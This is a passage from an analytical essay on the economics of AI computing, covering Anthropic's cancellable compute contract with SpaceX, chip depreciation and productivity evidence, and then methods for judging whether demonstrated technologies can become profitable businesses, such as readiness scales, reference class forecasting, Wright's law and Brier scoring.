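Anthropic and SpaceX have greatly enlarged the contract they had in June. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, in December, and up to $120.5 billion in total by some point in 2029. But Cape Fear Advisors (2026) explain in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that either company can leave on 90 days' notice after non-cancelable periods that end in January and March 2027. From December on, SpaceX can therefore count on four to six months of payments, or $12 billion to $19 billion. The other 85% or more of the total is closer to a soft order, though the customer is already paying.

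According to Musk, SpaceX itself asked for the short notice period. The company told the SEC that it could easily find other tenants because computing for advanced AI was scarce. That was plausible in 2026, when Anthropic was paying a premium for computers at short notice. But in a glut, Anthropic would be most likely to leave and other tenants would be hardest to find.

Musk has warned that lenders have almost stopped financing companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers, and that most of the 200 or more such companies will fail or merge (杨, 2026, *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光*). He has an interest in saying this because these companies compete with SpaceX, which also has revenue from Starlink.

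Most of Anthropic's other commitments are longer. As of the third quarter, it had promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and about $70 billion of that is due before September 2027, according to The Straits Times. If computing continued to cost 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $120 billion a year to spend $70 billion on it. That is about 77% more than its third-quarter revenue, which was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Two more quarters of 47% growth would be more than enough, but if growth stopped, Anthropic would owe its suppliers more than it takes in.

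### Why the investment may pay

Anthropic has the best evidence that customers value AI at more than it costs to provide. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers had each paid it at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had paid more than $10 million. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, so customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. People who try a product out of curiosity, or because a rival has it, rarely increase their spending that much.

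Its unit economics are probably good too. The 58 cents that Anthropic spends on computing out of each dollar includes research and the training of new models, so the computing for answering customers' questions must cost less. OpenAI's losses don't prove that it loses money on each answer, because it also spends heavily on research.

Anthropic has also used surprisingly little capital. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. At its adjusted profit of $2.5 billion a quarter, it would recover the roughly $10 billion it has used in about a year. Investors who bought shares in November are relying on much more growth, because an 8% return on $1.5 trillion is $120 billion a year, nearly twice Anthropic's current annual revenue.

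Falling costs should help that growth. In a September 2026 paper, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That 750-fold drop is unusually large, since the average rate would give a drop of about 47-fold over 18 months. But even at the average rate, a task that is too expensive for AI this year can be cheap the next.

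Customers are sensitive to cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) described companies' "sticker shock" at their AI bills. It also described a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which concluded that the companies had invested in AI but "the value didn't arrive". Customers nevertheless spent far more with Anthropic in the following quarter. Disappointed companies may have cut back while others spent more, or many may have expected savings too soon.

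### How cheaper AI can hurt the owners of old chips

A fall in the cost of AI helps customers but can ruin a company that bought its equipment at the old price. Suppose a company that rents out chips pays $50,000 for one chip and its share of a data center, and expects both to last five years. It spreads the price over those years in its accounts, which is called depreciation, and so records a cost of $10,000 a year. It rents the chip out for $18,000 in the first year and pays $4,000 a year for electricity and staff.

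If the rent stays at $18,000, the landlord has $14,000 a year left after running costs, or $70,000 over five years. That repays the $50,000 with a return of more than 8%. But suppose that each year new chips do the same work for 30% less, and the landlord has to cut its rent to match:

| Year | Rent | Left after running costs | Depreciation | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18,000 | $14,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
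| 2 | $12,600 | $8,600 | $10,000 | −$1,400 |
| 3 | $8,820 | $4,820 | $10,000 | −$5,180 |
| 4 | $6,174 | $2,174 | $10,000 | −$7,826 |
| 5 | $4,322 | $322 | $10,000 | −$9,678 |
| Total | $49,916 | $29,916 | $50,000 | −$20,084 |

The landlord never recovers $20,000 of its $50,000, but like the airship company, it should keep operating. Cheaper AI may lead customers to use ten times as much of it, but a chip that was already busy all day can't do any more work. Most of the extra work goes to newer chips, which have to be bought.

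The landlord in the example also reports a profit in the first year, and an outsider who saw only those accounts would think the investment was going well. SpaceX's AI business made its first profit in the third quarter of 2026. Its computing capacity had grown from 0.6 to 1.7 gigawatts in a year, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026), so about two-thirds of that capacity was also in its first year. The profit is evidence that the rent exceeds current costs, but not that it will still do so in the fourth year.

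The rent for a chip need not fall as fast as the cost of AI, which drops 13-fold a year. Much of that improvement comes from better models, which can also run on old chips and make an hour on them more useful. The rent depends on what new chips cost for the same work and on how scarce computing is. In 2026 computing was scarce enough to keep old chips valuable. If the rent in the example fell by only 10% a year, the landlord would recover about $53,700, a little more than it had paid.

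A long contract at a fixed price moves this risk to the tenant. If rents fall, Anthropic will still pay the old price on its long contracts, while a rival that signed later will pay less and can charge its customers less. Competition is already affecting Anthropic's prices. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so revenue grew 47% instead of 52%.

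### What AI has done for productivity

Businesses outside the technology industry will keep paying for AI only if it makes or saves them money. Bond yields around model releases can't establish whether it does, since they show at most what investors expect.

The most detailed evidence is about programmers, who are among the heaviest users of AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, and AI may not have sped up those steps as much. Releases and downloads are imperfect measures, because many companies write software for their own use and never release it, and a better program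 still counts as one release. If customers paid more for new software, or companies saved more with their own, that would be much stronger evidence of value than more code.

In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the rising stock market. Most of the money went to imports, which don't add to American output. His estimate measures the effect of spending on AI rather than of using it. A data center adds to GDP during construction even if it later stands empty, just as Concorde created work for British and French factories. Furman called the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large".

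National productivity figures don't show a surge. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. But a real gain could easily be too small to show up in these figures at this stage. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue of about $108 billion a year is roughly a third of one percent of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. Even if every customer got value worth twice what it paid, the net gain would be about a third of one percent of GDP, which is hard to detect because productivity growth varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

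If AI revenue grew tenfold, the same calculation would give a gain of more than 3% of GDP, which would be hard to miss. If productivity still didn't rise, customers would probably be paying for more AI than they could use well, and some would eventually cut back. Higher productivity would make customers more likely to keep paying, but it wouldn't guarantee a return to the companies that own the computers, because competition could pass most of the benefit to customers.

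## Signals that separate a working technology from a viable business

Anthropic and SpaceX publish accounts, so investors can use real figures to argue about the returns on AI. Most companies that raise money after a demonstration have no such figures, so their backers have to rely on earlier signs. Good evidence supports some of these signs, but others are based on little more than common sense.

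### Readiness scales

Engineers and funding agencies often rate a technology's maturity on a scale that NASA researcher Stan Sadin devised in 1974. The scale began with seven levels and has had nine since the 1990s, according to NASA. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* puts an idea at level 1 when researchers have reported its basic principles. A component that works in the laboratory is at level 4, a prototype that works in its real operating environment at level 7, and a product that has completed a successful mission at level 9.

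To pass a level on NASA's technology readiness scale, a team has to document something, such as test results that agree with its calculations. None of the definitions or criteria covers cost, price or customers. Concorde, the Space Shuttle and Iridium's first satellites could all have been rated level 9. The scale works well for NASA's purpose, which was to judge whether equipment was ready to fly, but a high level is evidence only of technical feasibility.

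The Australian Renewable Energy Agency (ARENA) uses NASA's scale for early research, as ARENA's *Technology and commercial readiness tools* explains. But its predecessor had found that the scale left out much of what mattered once a technology reached the demonstration stage. ARENA therefore developed the Commercial Readiness Index, which has six levels, summarized in European Science-Media Hub's *Technological and commercial readiness*:

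1. The business exists only as a plan.
2. A company tries the technology on the market.
3. Production scales up.
4. The technology has several commercial applications.
5. Competition drives widespread use.
6. The technology is "bankable", so lenders regard it as an ordinary investment.

Users of the index also score eight indicators separately, including costs, regulation, and the supply chain and its skills. A technology can score 5 for technical performance and still spread very little because its supply chain scores 2.

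IEA RETD TCP's *Commercial Readiness Index Assessment* (2017), a review for an international renewable energy program, applied the index to solar power in Germany and offshore wind in Britain. German solar would have scored about 2.5 in 1998 and had almost reached level 6 by 2017. The review found the index useful for identifying obstacles, but subjective enough that two people can give the same technology different scores. Both technologies had already succeeded, so the review couldn't show whether a high score predicts profit.

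Even a deserved top score applies to a technology rather than to the companies that make it. Germany paid for much of the early growth in solar power, but Chinese manufacturers learned to make the panels more cheaply. In 2010 China's solar exports to Germany were worth $7.6 billion, nearly as much as Germany's solar exports to the whole world.

### Who ran the demonstration

On December 1, 2016, the truck maker Nikola unveiled a prototype at an event it broadcast online. Its founder, Trevor Milton, said the truck "fully functions and works", but it had no gears or motors, according to *Trevor Milton Sentenced To Four Years In Prison For Securities Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). For a 2018 video, a crew towed the truck to the top of a hill and the driver released the brakes. The road looked flat on screen. An investor could have discovered the problem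 at once by asking to see the truck turn around and drive back.

Nikola agreed in 2021 to pay $125 million to settle fraud charges (SEC, *Nikola Corporation to Pay $125 Million to Resolve Fraud Charges*, 2021) and filed for bankruptcy in February 2025 (Fortune, *Nikola Motor*). An Arizona judge has ruled that the pardon of Milton, Nikola's former CEO, does not protect him from investors' civil claims (Law360, *Ex-Nikola CEO's Pardon Doesn't Let Him Beat Investor Suit*).

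Few companies go as far as Nikola, but even an honest demonstration can mislead people. Suppose a machine works on one attempt in ten. A company that films 20 attempts in private has an 88% chance of recording at least one success. The film would be genuine, but viewers would learn almost nothing from it about how reliable the machine is.

Viewers learn more from a demonstration when someone other than the developer chooses the task and counts the failures. The team behind the 1954 translation demonstration picked its own sentences, and the machine could translate little else. In the first year of the desert race for driverless cars, DARPA chose the course, and everyone could see that no vehicle got beyond eight miles.

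An independent test is strong evidence that a technology works, because it rules out the easiest ways to produce a misleading success. It is much weaker evidence that the technology will be profitable. Watson answered quiz questions that IBM hadn't written, yet IBM's health business still disappointed. A test helps assess economic feasibility only if it also measures cost, as DARPA's quantum program is meant to do.

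### Cost overruns in first-of-a-kind plants

Companies usually estimate the cost of a new technology before they have built it at full size. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) examines how such estimates go wrong. The study was done for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and covered 44 chemical, oil and mineral plants in North America. The 34 participating companies supplied some 400 items of information about each plant.

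The cost analysis used 106 estimates for 40 of the plants. The earliest estimates averaged only 49% of the final cost, so these plants cost roughly twice as much as expected. Estimates made after the detailed engineering was complete averaged 93%. These figures exclude the effects of unexpected inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and changes in the size of the plant. Together, these factors explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall, though companies often blamed them.

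Merrow and colleagues then looked for facts that a planner could know early and that would predict the error. Their equation, with rounded figures, is

estimated cost / final cost = 1.12 − 0.0030N − 0.021I − 0.011S + 0.0011D − 0.040V

N is the percentage of the estimated cost spent on technology nobody has used commercially. I is a score from 0 to 5 for trouble with impurities during development, and S is the number of linked steps in the process. D measures how complete the estimate is, as the percentage of three easily forgotten items, such as the cost of land, that it includes. V runs from 2, for a fully engineered project on a known site, to 8, for one with no engineering and no site. If the process is still in research and development, V's multiplier rises from 0.040 to 0.064.

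The table applies the equation to three plants. Each plant has five steps and an estimated cost of $1 billion, and each estimate includes one of the three items. Both new plants have an impurity score of 3.

| Plant | Predicted final cost |
|---|---|
| Proven technology, well-defined project (V = 3) | $1.02 billion |
| Half new technology, well-defined project (V = 3) | $1.30 billion |
| Half new technology, vague project (V = 6), still in research and development | $1.97 billion |

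New plants also tended to produce less than planned. Financial plans typically assumed that a plant would run at 85% to 95% of capacity, but more than half of the plants missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up. If the last plant in the table ran at 50% of capacity instead of 90%, its construction cost per unit of output would be about three and a half times the forecast, too high for most business plans to work.

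The equation explained 83% of the variation in the accuracy of the estimates, and for 88 of the 106 it came within ten percentage points. That is a very good fit, but the researchers measured it on the same plants they had used to derive the equation. They had started with three factors, which explained 73%, and added others after examining the remaining errors. A formula built this way usually does less well on new cases. Companies also chose which plants to submit, and the sample excludes plants they abandoned before completion.

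Merrow and colleagues warned that their exact figures might not apply elsewhere and advised companies to fit the equation to their own past projects. It would be a mistake to use the equation for a rocket or a satellite. But the general finding, that early estimates for unproven technology are much too low and that vague plans make them worse, probably holds well beyond chemical plants. Concorde's estimated cost, for example, more than tripled after adjusting for inflation.

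### Comparing a project with others like it

A simpler way to correct a forecast is to look at how similar projects turned out. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team writing a school curriculum. Its members guessed that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Then one of them, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. He had ignored this when making his own guess, and the team ended up taking eight years.

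Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, retells the story in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) to explain reference class forecasting. A planner first finds a reference class, a set of comparable past projects, then works out how their results were distributed, and finally compares the new project with them. The comparison moves the planner's best guess toward the average of the class and widens the range around it. In a version that Kahneman proposed with Amos Tversky,

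corrected forecast = class average + p × (own forecast − class average)

Here p measures how well people have predicted differences between projects in the class, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose a company promises a service in two years, similar services took five years on average, and p is 0.3. The corrected forecast is 5 + 0.3 × (2 − 5), or 4.1 years.

Governments have used the method for railways and roads. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), also by Flyvbjerg, describes cost data that he and the consultancy Cowi compiled in 2004 for Britain's Department for Transport. Under the resulting guidance, rail planners added 40% to the budget if they would accept an even chance of an overrun, and 57% if they would accept only a one-in-five chance. Flyvbjerg argues that planners who skip this step will probably underestimate costs badly unless they have reason to think they are much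 better forecasters than their colleagues were.

SpaceX's supporters think its team is exceptional. They can test this by comparing the company's past promises with what it delivered. Based on its past delays, Granda recommends adding about two years to any date the company gives. This is a more useful way to account for SpaceX's skill than believing the next date because earlier skeptics were wrong.

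The method's main weakness is the choice of reference class. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), another paper by Flyvbjerg, concedes that the choice is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, the kind most dramatic demonstrations involve. Someone forecasting the cost of orbital data centers could use satellite networks, ground data centers or SpaceX's rockets. They could also use a broader set, such as the 52 civilian projects, costing from $500 million to more than $10 billion, examined in *Understanding the Outcomes of Mega-Projects* (Merrow, McDonnell and Arguden, 1988). Each class would give a different forecast, and an advocate can easily pick the most flattering.

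It is also easy to read too much into a small group of similar companies. Around 2000, four satellite communications companies, Iridium, ICO, ORBCOMM and Globalstar, went bankrupt. Their bankruptcies didn't prove that Starlink would fail too. A standard rule for small samples, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, still gives the next company a one-in-six chance of success.

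Other researchers, including the construction researcher Peter Love, have objected that the size of an overrun depends heavily on which estimate it is measured from. RAND's figures support this, since the average estimate rose from 49% to 93% of the final cost as engineering advanced. A planner should therefore compare early estimates only with other early estimates. Flyvbjerg helped develop the method and has advised governments on it, so his claim that it usually beats ordinary forecasts needs confirmation from others. Still, the method is cheap to use, and it is hard to justify skipping it when a reasonable reference class exists.

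### Wright's law and the cost of getting cheaper

Companies often admit that a product is too expensive now but promise that its cost will fall. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, observed that the cost of building an airplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. This pattern is now known as Wright's law, and the percentage is the learning rate. With a learning rate L,

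cost after d doublings = cost now × (1 − L)ᵈ

Launch prices have to fall about sixfold before solar power in orbit can match off-grid power on the ground. At a learning rate of 20%, that takes about eight doublings, or some 260 times the output to date. The answer changes greatly with the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Doublings needed for a sixfold cut | Total output compared with today |
|---|---|---|
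| 10% | 17 | about 130,000 times |
| 20% | 8 | about 260 times |
| 30% | 5 | about 33 times |

Somebody has to pay for the expensive units built before costs fall. If a company has built ten machines, the last for $6 million, and a rival sells a similar one for $1 million, the company would lose about $1.2 billion by matching that price until its own cost fell to $1 million at the 20% rate. It would still have to recover that loss afterward. A presentation that shows only the falling cost curve leaves out the loss.

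Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law and other rules on 62 technologies, including computer memory, aluminum and beer. They fitted each rule to the data available up to an earlier year, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. This is a stronger test than RAND's because it judges each rule on results that were not used to fit it.

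Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a rule that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year did almost as well. Production of most of the technologies had grown at a fairly steady rate, so the two rules gave nearly the same predictions. The results therefore don't show how much extra production lowers costs. A company that plans to double its output every few months, much faster than usual, can't assume its costs will fall correspondingly fast.

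The forecasts were also less certain for later years. Nagy and colleagues used data on home solar systems up to 2009 to project that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, which runs from almost free to about twice the cost of coal power when they wrote.

The sample included only technologies with at least ten years of continuous data on cost and production, which excluded products that failed within a few years. The study is therefore good evidence that the costs of established technologies tend to keep falling, but weak evidence that a new technology's cost will start to fall. Even if it does, it may never fall far enough for the technology to be profitable.

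A new design, such as a reusable booster, can lower costs faster than the learning curve predicts because it removes a cost instead of gradually reducing it. In the example above, a design that immediately cut the cost to a third would leave only a twofold reduction, which takes about three doublings at a 20% learning rate instead of eight. But the company still has to show that the new design is cheaper, which it can't do from the old curve.

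A single demonstration provides only one cost, which is consistent with any learning rate. If the first machine costs $6 million, the thousandth would cost about $2.1 million at a learning rate of 10% and $170,000 at 30%. The first machine's cost may also be a poor starting point, because engineers often build prototypes by hand and replace much of the design before production begins.

### What a buyer loses by leaving

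Orders look like better evidence of demand than forecasts, but their value depends on what it would cost the buyer to back out.

| Commitment | What the buyer loses by leaving | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Option or letter of intent | Little or nothing | Pan Am's and TWA's options on Concorde |
| Non-refundable deposit | The deposit | American Airlines' first 20 Overtures |
| Cancellable contract | Payments during the notice period | Anthropic's rental of SpaceX computers |
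| Take-or-pay contract | The price of an agreed minimum, even if it takes nothing | Many long-term natural gas contracts |

The share of the price that a buyer can't avoid paying is a rough measure of how firm an order is. Pan Am and TWA put down deposits of a third of one percent of Concorde's price and got them back. Anthropic is committed to roughly 10% to 16% of its $120.5 billion contract with SpaceX. Under a take-or-pay contract the share can be close to 100%, which is why gas companies can borrow against such contracts to build pipelines and export terminals.

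Companies sometimes blur the difference between reservations and binding orders. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, claimed that reservations for the company's trucks were binding orders worth billions of dollars, but customers could cancel the vast majority at any time. An investor can check such a claim by asking to see the cancellation clause.

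Even a take-or-pay contract doesn't guarantee revenue. The buyer normally owes nothing if the seller can't deliver what it promised, so a contract for an unfinished product still depends on the engineering succeeding. The buyer also has to be able to pay, and OpenAI's ability to pay depends on investors continuing to fund it.

The ranking follows from what each side stands to lose. Concorde's history fits it, since only British Airways and Air France took delivery. But nobody seems to have measured how often each kind of commitment turns into revenue across industries. A soft order may also come from a serious buyer who sensibly refuses to sign before seeing the product.

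### Repeat customers and cheaper rivals

Repeat purchases at a price that covers the product's cost are the best evidence of demand, though they take the longest to appear. People may buy a new product once out of curiosity, but if they keep buying it at that price, they probably find it worth the money.

Whether a product is profitable can depend on how long customers stay, which early sales figures don't show. SpaceX at first lost about $2,500 on each Starlink dish. If it cleared $50 a month from each subscriber after running costs, it would need 50 months to recover that loss. If 2% of subscribers left each month, the average subscriber would stay for 50 months (1 / 0.02) and the company would break even on the dish. If 4% left, the average stay would be 25 months and the company would recover only half of the loss.

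Subsidies, whether from a government or the seller's investors, make repeat purchases harder to interpret. German households bought solar panels for years because a guaranteed price for their electricity made the purchase attractive. When the government reduced its support, new installations slowed. But the subsidies had also created a mass market that helped make panels much cheaper, so subsidized demand can eventually lead to unsubsidized demand. Useful signals are the share of the price that the subsidy covers and whether that share is falling.

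A product can also improve on schedule and still lose because its rival improves too. Iridium had this problem with mobile phones. Suppose a new technology costs three times as much as the existing one, and its cost falls by 20% a year. If the rival's cost doesn't change, the new technology catches up in about five years. If the rival's cost falls by 10% a year, catching up takes more than nine years, and if it falls by 20%, the new technology never catches up.

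Investors have good reason to expect rivals to improve, since falling costs were common across very different industries in the study of 62 technologies. A forecast that compares a company's future product with its rival's present price is therefore almost always too favorable. Solar power, however, had the advantage of competing with coal power, which Nagy and colleagues did not expect to become cheaper.

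### The main cases when they were announced

The table scores nine projects on what people could have known when each one was announced or first demonstrated. "Yes" always counts in the project's favor.

| Project | Works at full scale | Outside test | Running cost measured | Firm orders | Repeat sales without subsidy | Rival's cost steady | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1954 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Poor value ten years later |
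| Concorde, 1962 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Capital lost |
| Space Shuttle, 1972 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Costlier than older rockets |
| Iridium, 1990 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Bankrupt, then revived |
| Watson in medicine, 2011 | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Sold, apparently at a heavy loss |
| Starlink, 2015 | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Large operating profit |
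| Reused Falcon 9, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Cheaper launches for SpaceX |
| AI data centers, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Unknown |
| Orbital data centers, 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | Disputed | Unknown |

Several scores are matters of judgment. Watson gets "partly" for an outside test because the quiz was fair but did not test medical knowledge. Starlink gets "partly" for running cost because SpaceX knew what its rockets cost to launch but had not yet made the satellites or dishes.

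Most projects score badly at first, whether or not they later succeed. Starlink's row in the table is almost the same as the Space Shuttle's, and an investor who demanded several favorable signals in 2015 would have rejected both. The signals became more useful as evidence arrived. By 2020 Starlink had satellites in orbit and paying customers. NASA knew after a few years of Shuttle flights that refurbishment took months. Early investors can use the table better as a list of things to find out before paying the next installment than as a way to pick winners.

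A project's score also depends on the date chosen. Falcon 9 scores well because its row starts with the first flight of a used booster in 2017. In 2011, when SpaceX announced that it would try to reuse its rockets, the same project would have looked much more like Starlink.

### How to test a checklist

The table can't show that these signals work, because whoever chose the cases and columns already knew the results. Seven of the nine projects have a result. A yes-or-no signal no better than a coin toss has a 1 in 128 chance of sorting all seven correctly, but someone who tries 50 such signals has about a 32% chance of finding at least one that does. Goldfarb and Kirsch reduced a similar problem by testing their conditions for a bubble, unchanged, on a second group of innovations.

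A better test would start with a rule for choosing companies, such as including every company that raises more than $100 million within a year of its first public demonstration. Someone would score each company on the signals straight away and publish a forecast with a date, a threshold and a probability. An outsider would later check the results, including those of companies that had quietly closed.

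Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of

(probability given − result)²

where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose 30 of 100 companies succeed. Someone who gave every company a 30% chance would score 0.21. Suppose the checklist instead gave 40 companies a 60% chance, of which 24 succeeded, and the other 60 a 10% chance, of which 6 succeeded. Its score would be 0.15, so the checklist would have added something to the average success rate. If it scored 0.21 or worse, investors could ignore it.

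Granda has listed SpaceX's pending promises with a more cautious date for each. SpaceX had aimed to start launching its Starlink V3 satellites in the first half of 2026, but Granda expected the second half of 2026 or 2027. The first ones launched on September 28, so his estimate was more accurate. He also expected SpaceX to miss its target of 25 million Starlink subscribers by the end of 2026. That target now looks out of reach, since SpaceX had little more than half that number at the end of September.

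A third promise is harder to score. SpaceX said Starship would deliver commercial payloads in the second half of 2026, while Granda expected this in 2027 or 2028. The September flight carried SpaceX's own satellites. If those count as commercial payloads, SpaceX was on time and Granda was too pessimistic. Forecasters need to settle such questions in advance and give a probability, which Granda's list doesn't include.

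Few of the promises on the list concern profit. For orbital data centers, a useful forecast might give the probability that, by the end of 2032, they will have earned more than their running costs for four straight quarters, according to audited accounts. A second forecast could cover whether they are on course to repay what they cost to build and launch. Scoring either forecast would require SpaceX to report the results of its orbital data centers separately from those on the ground.
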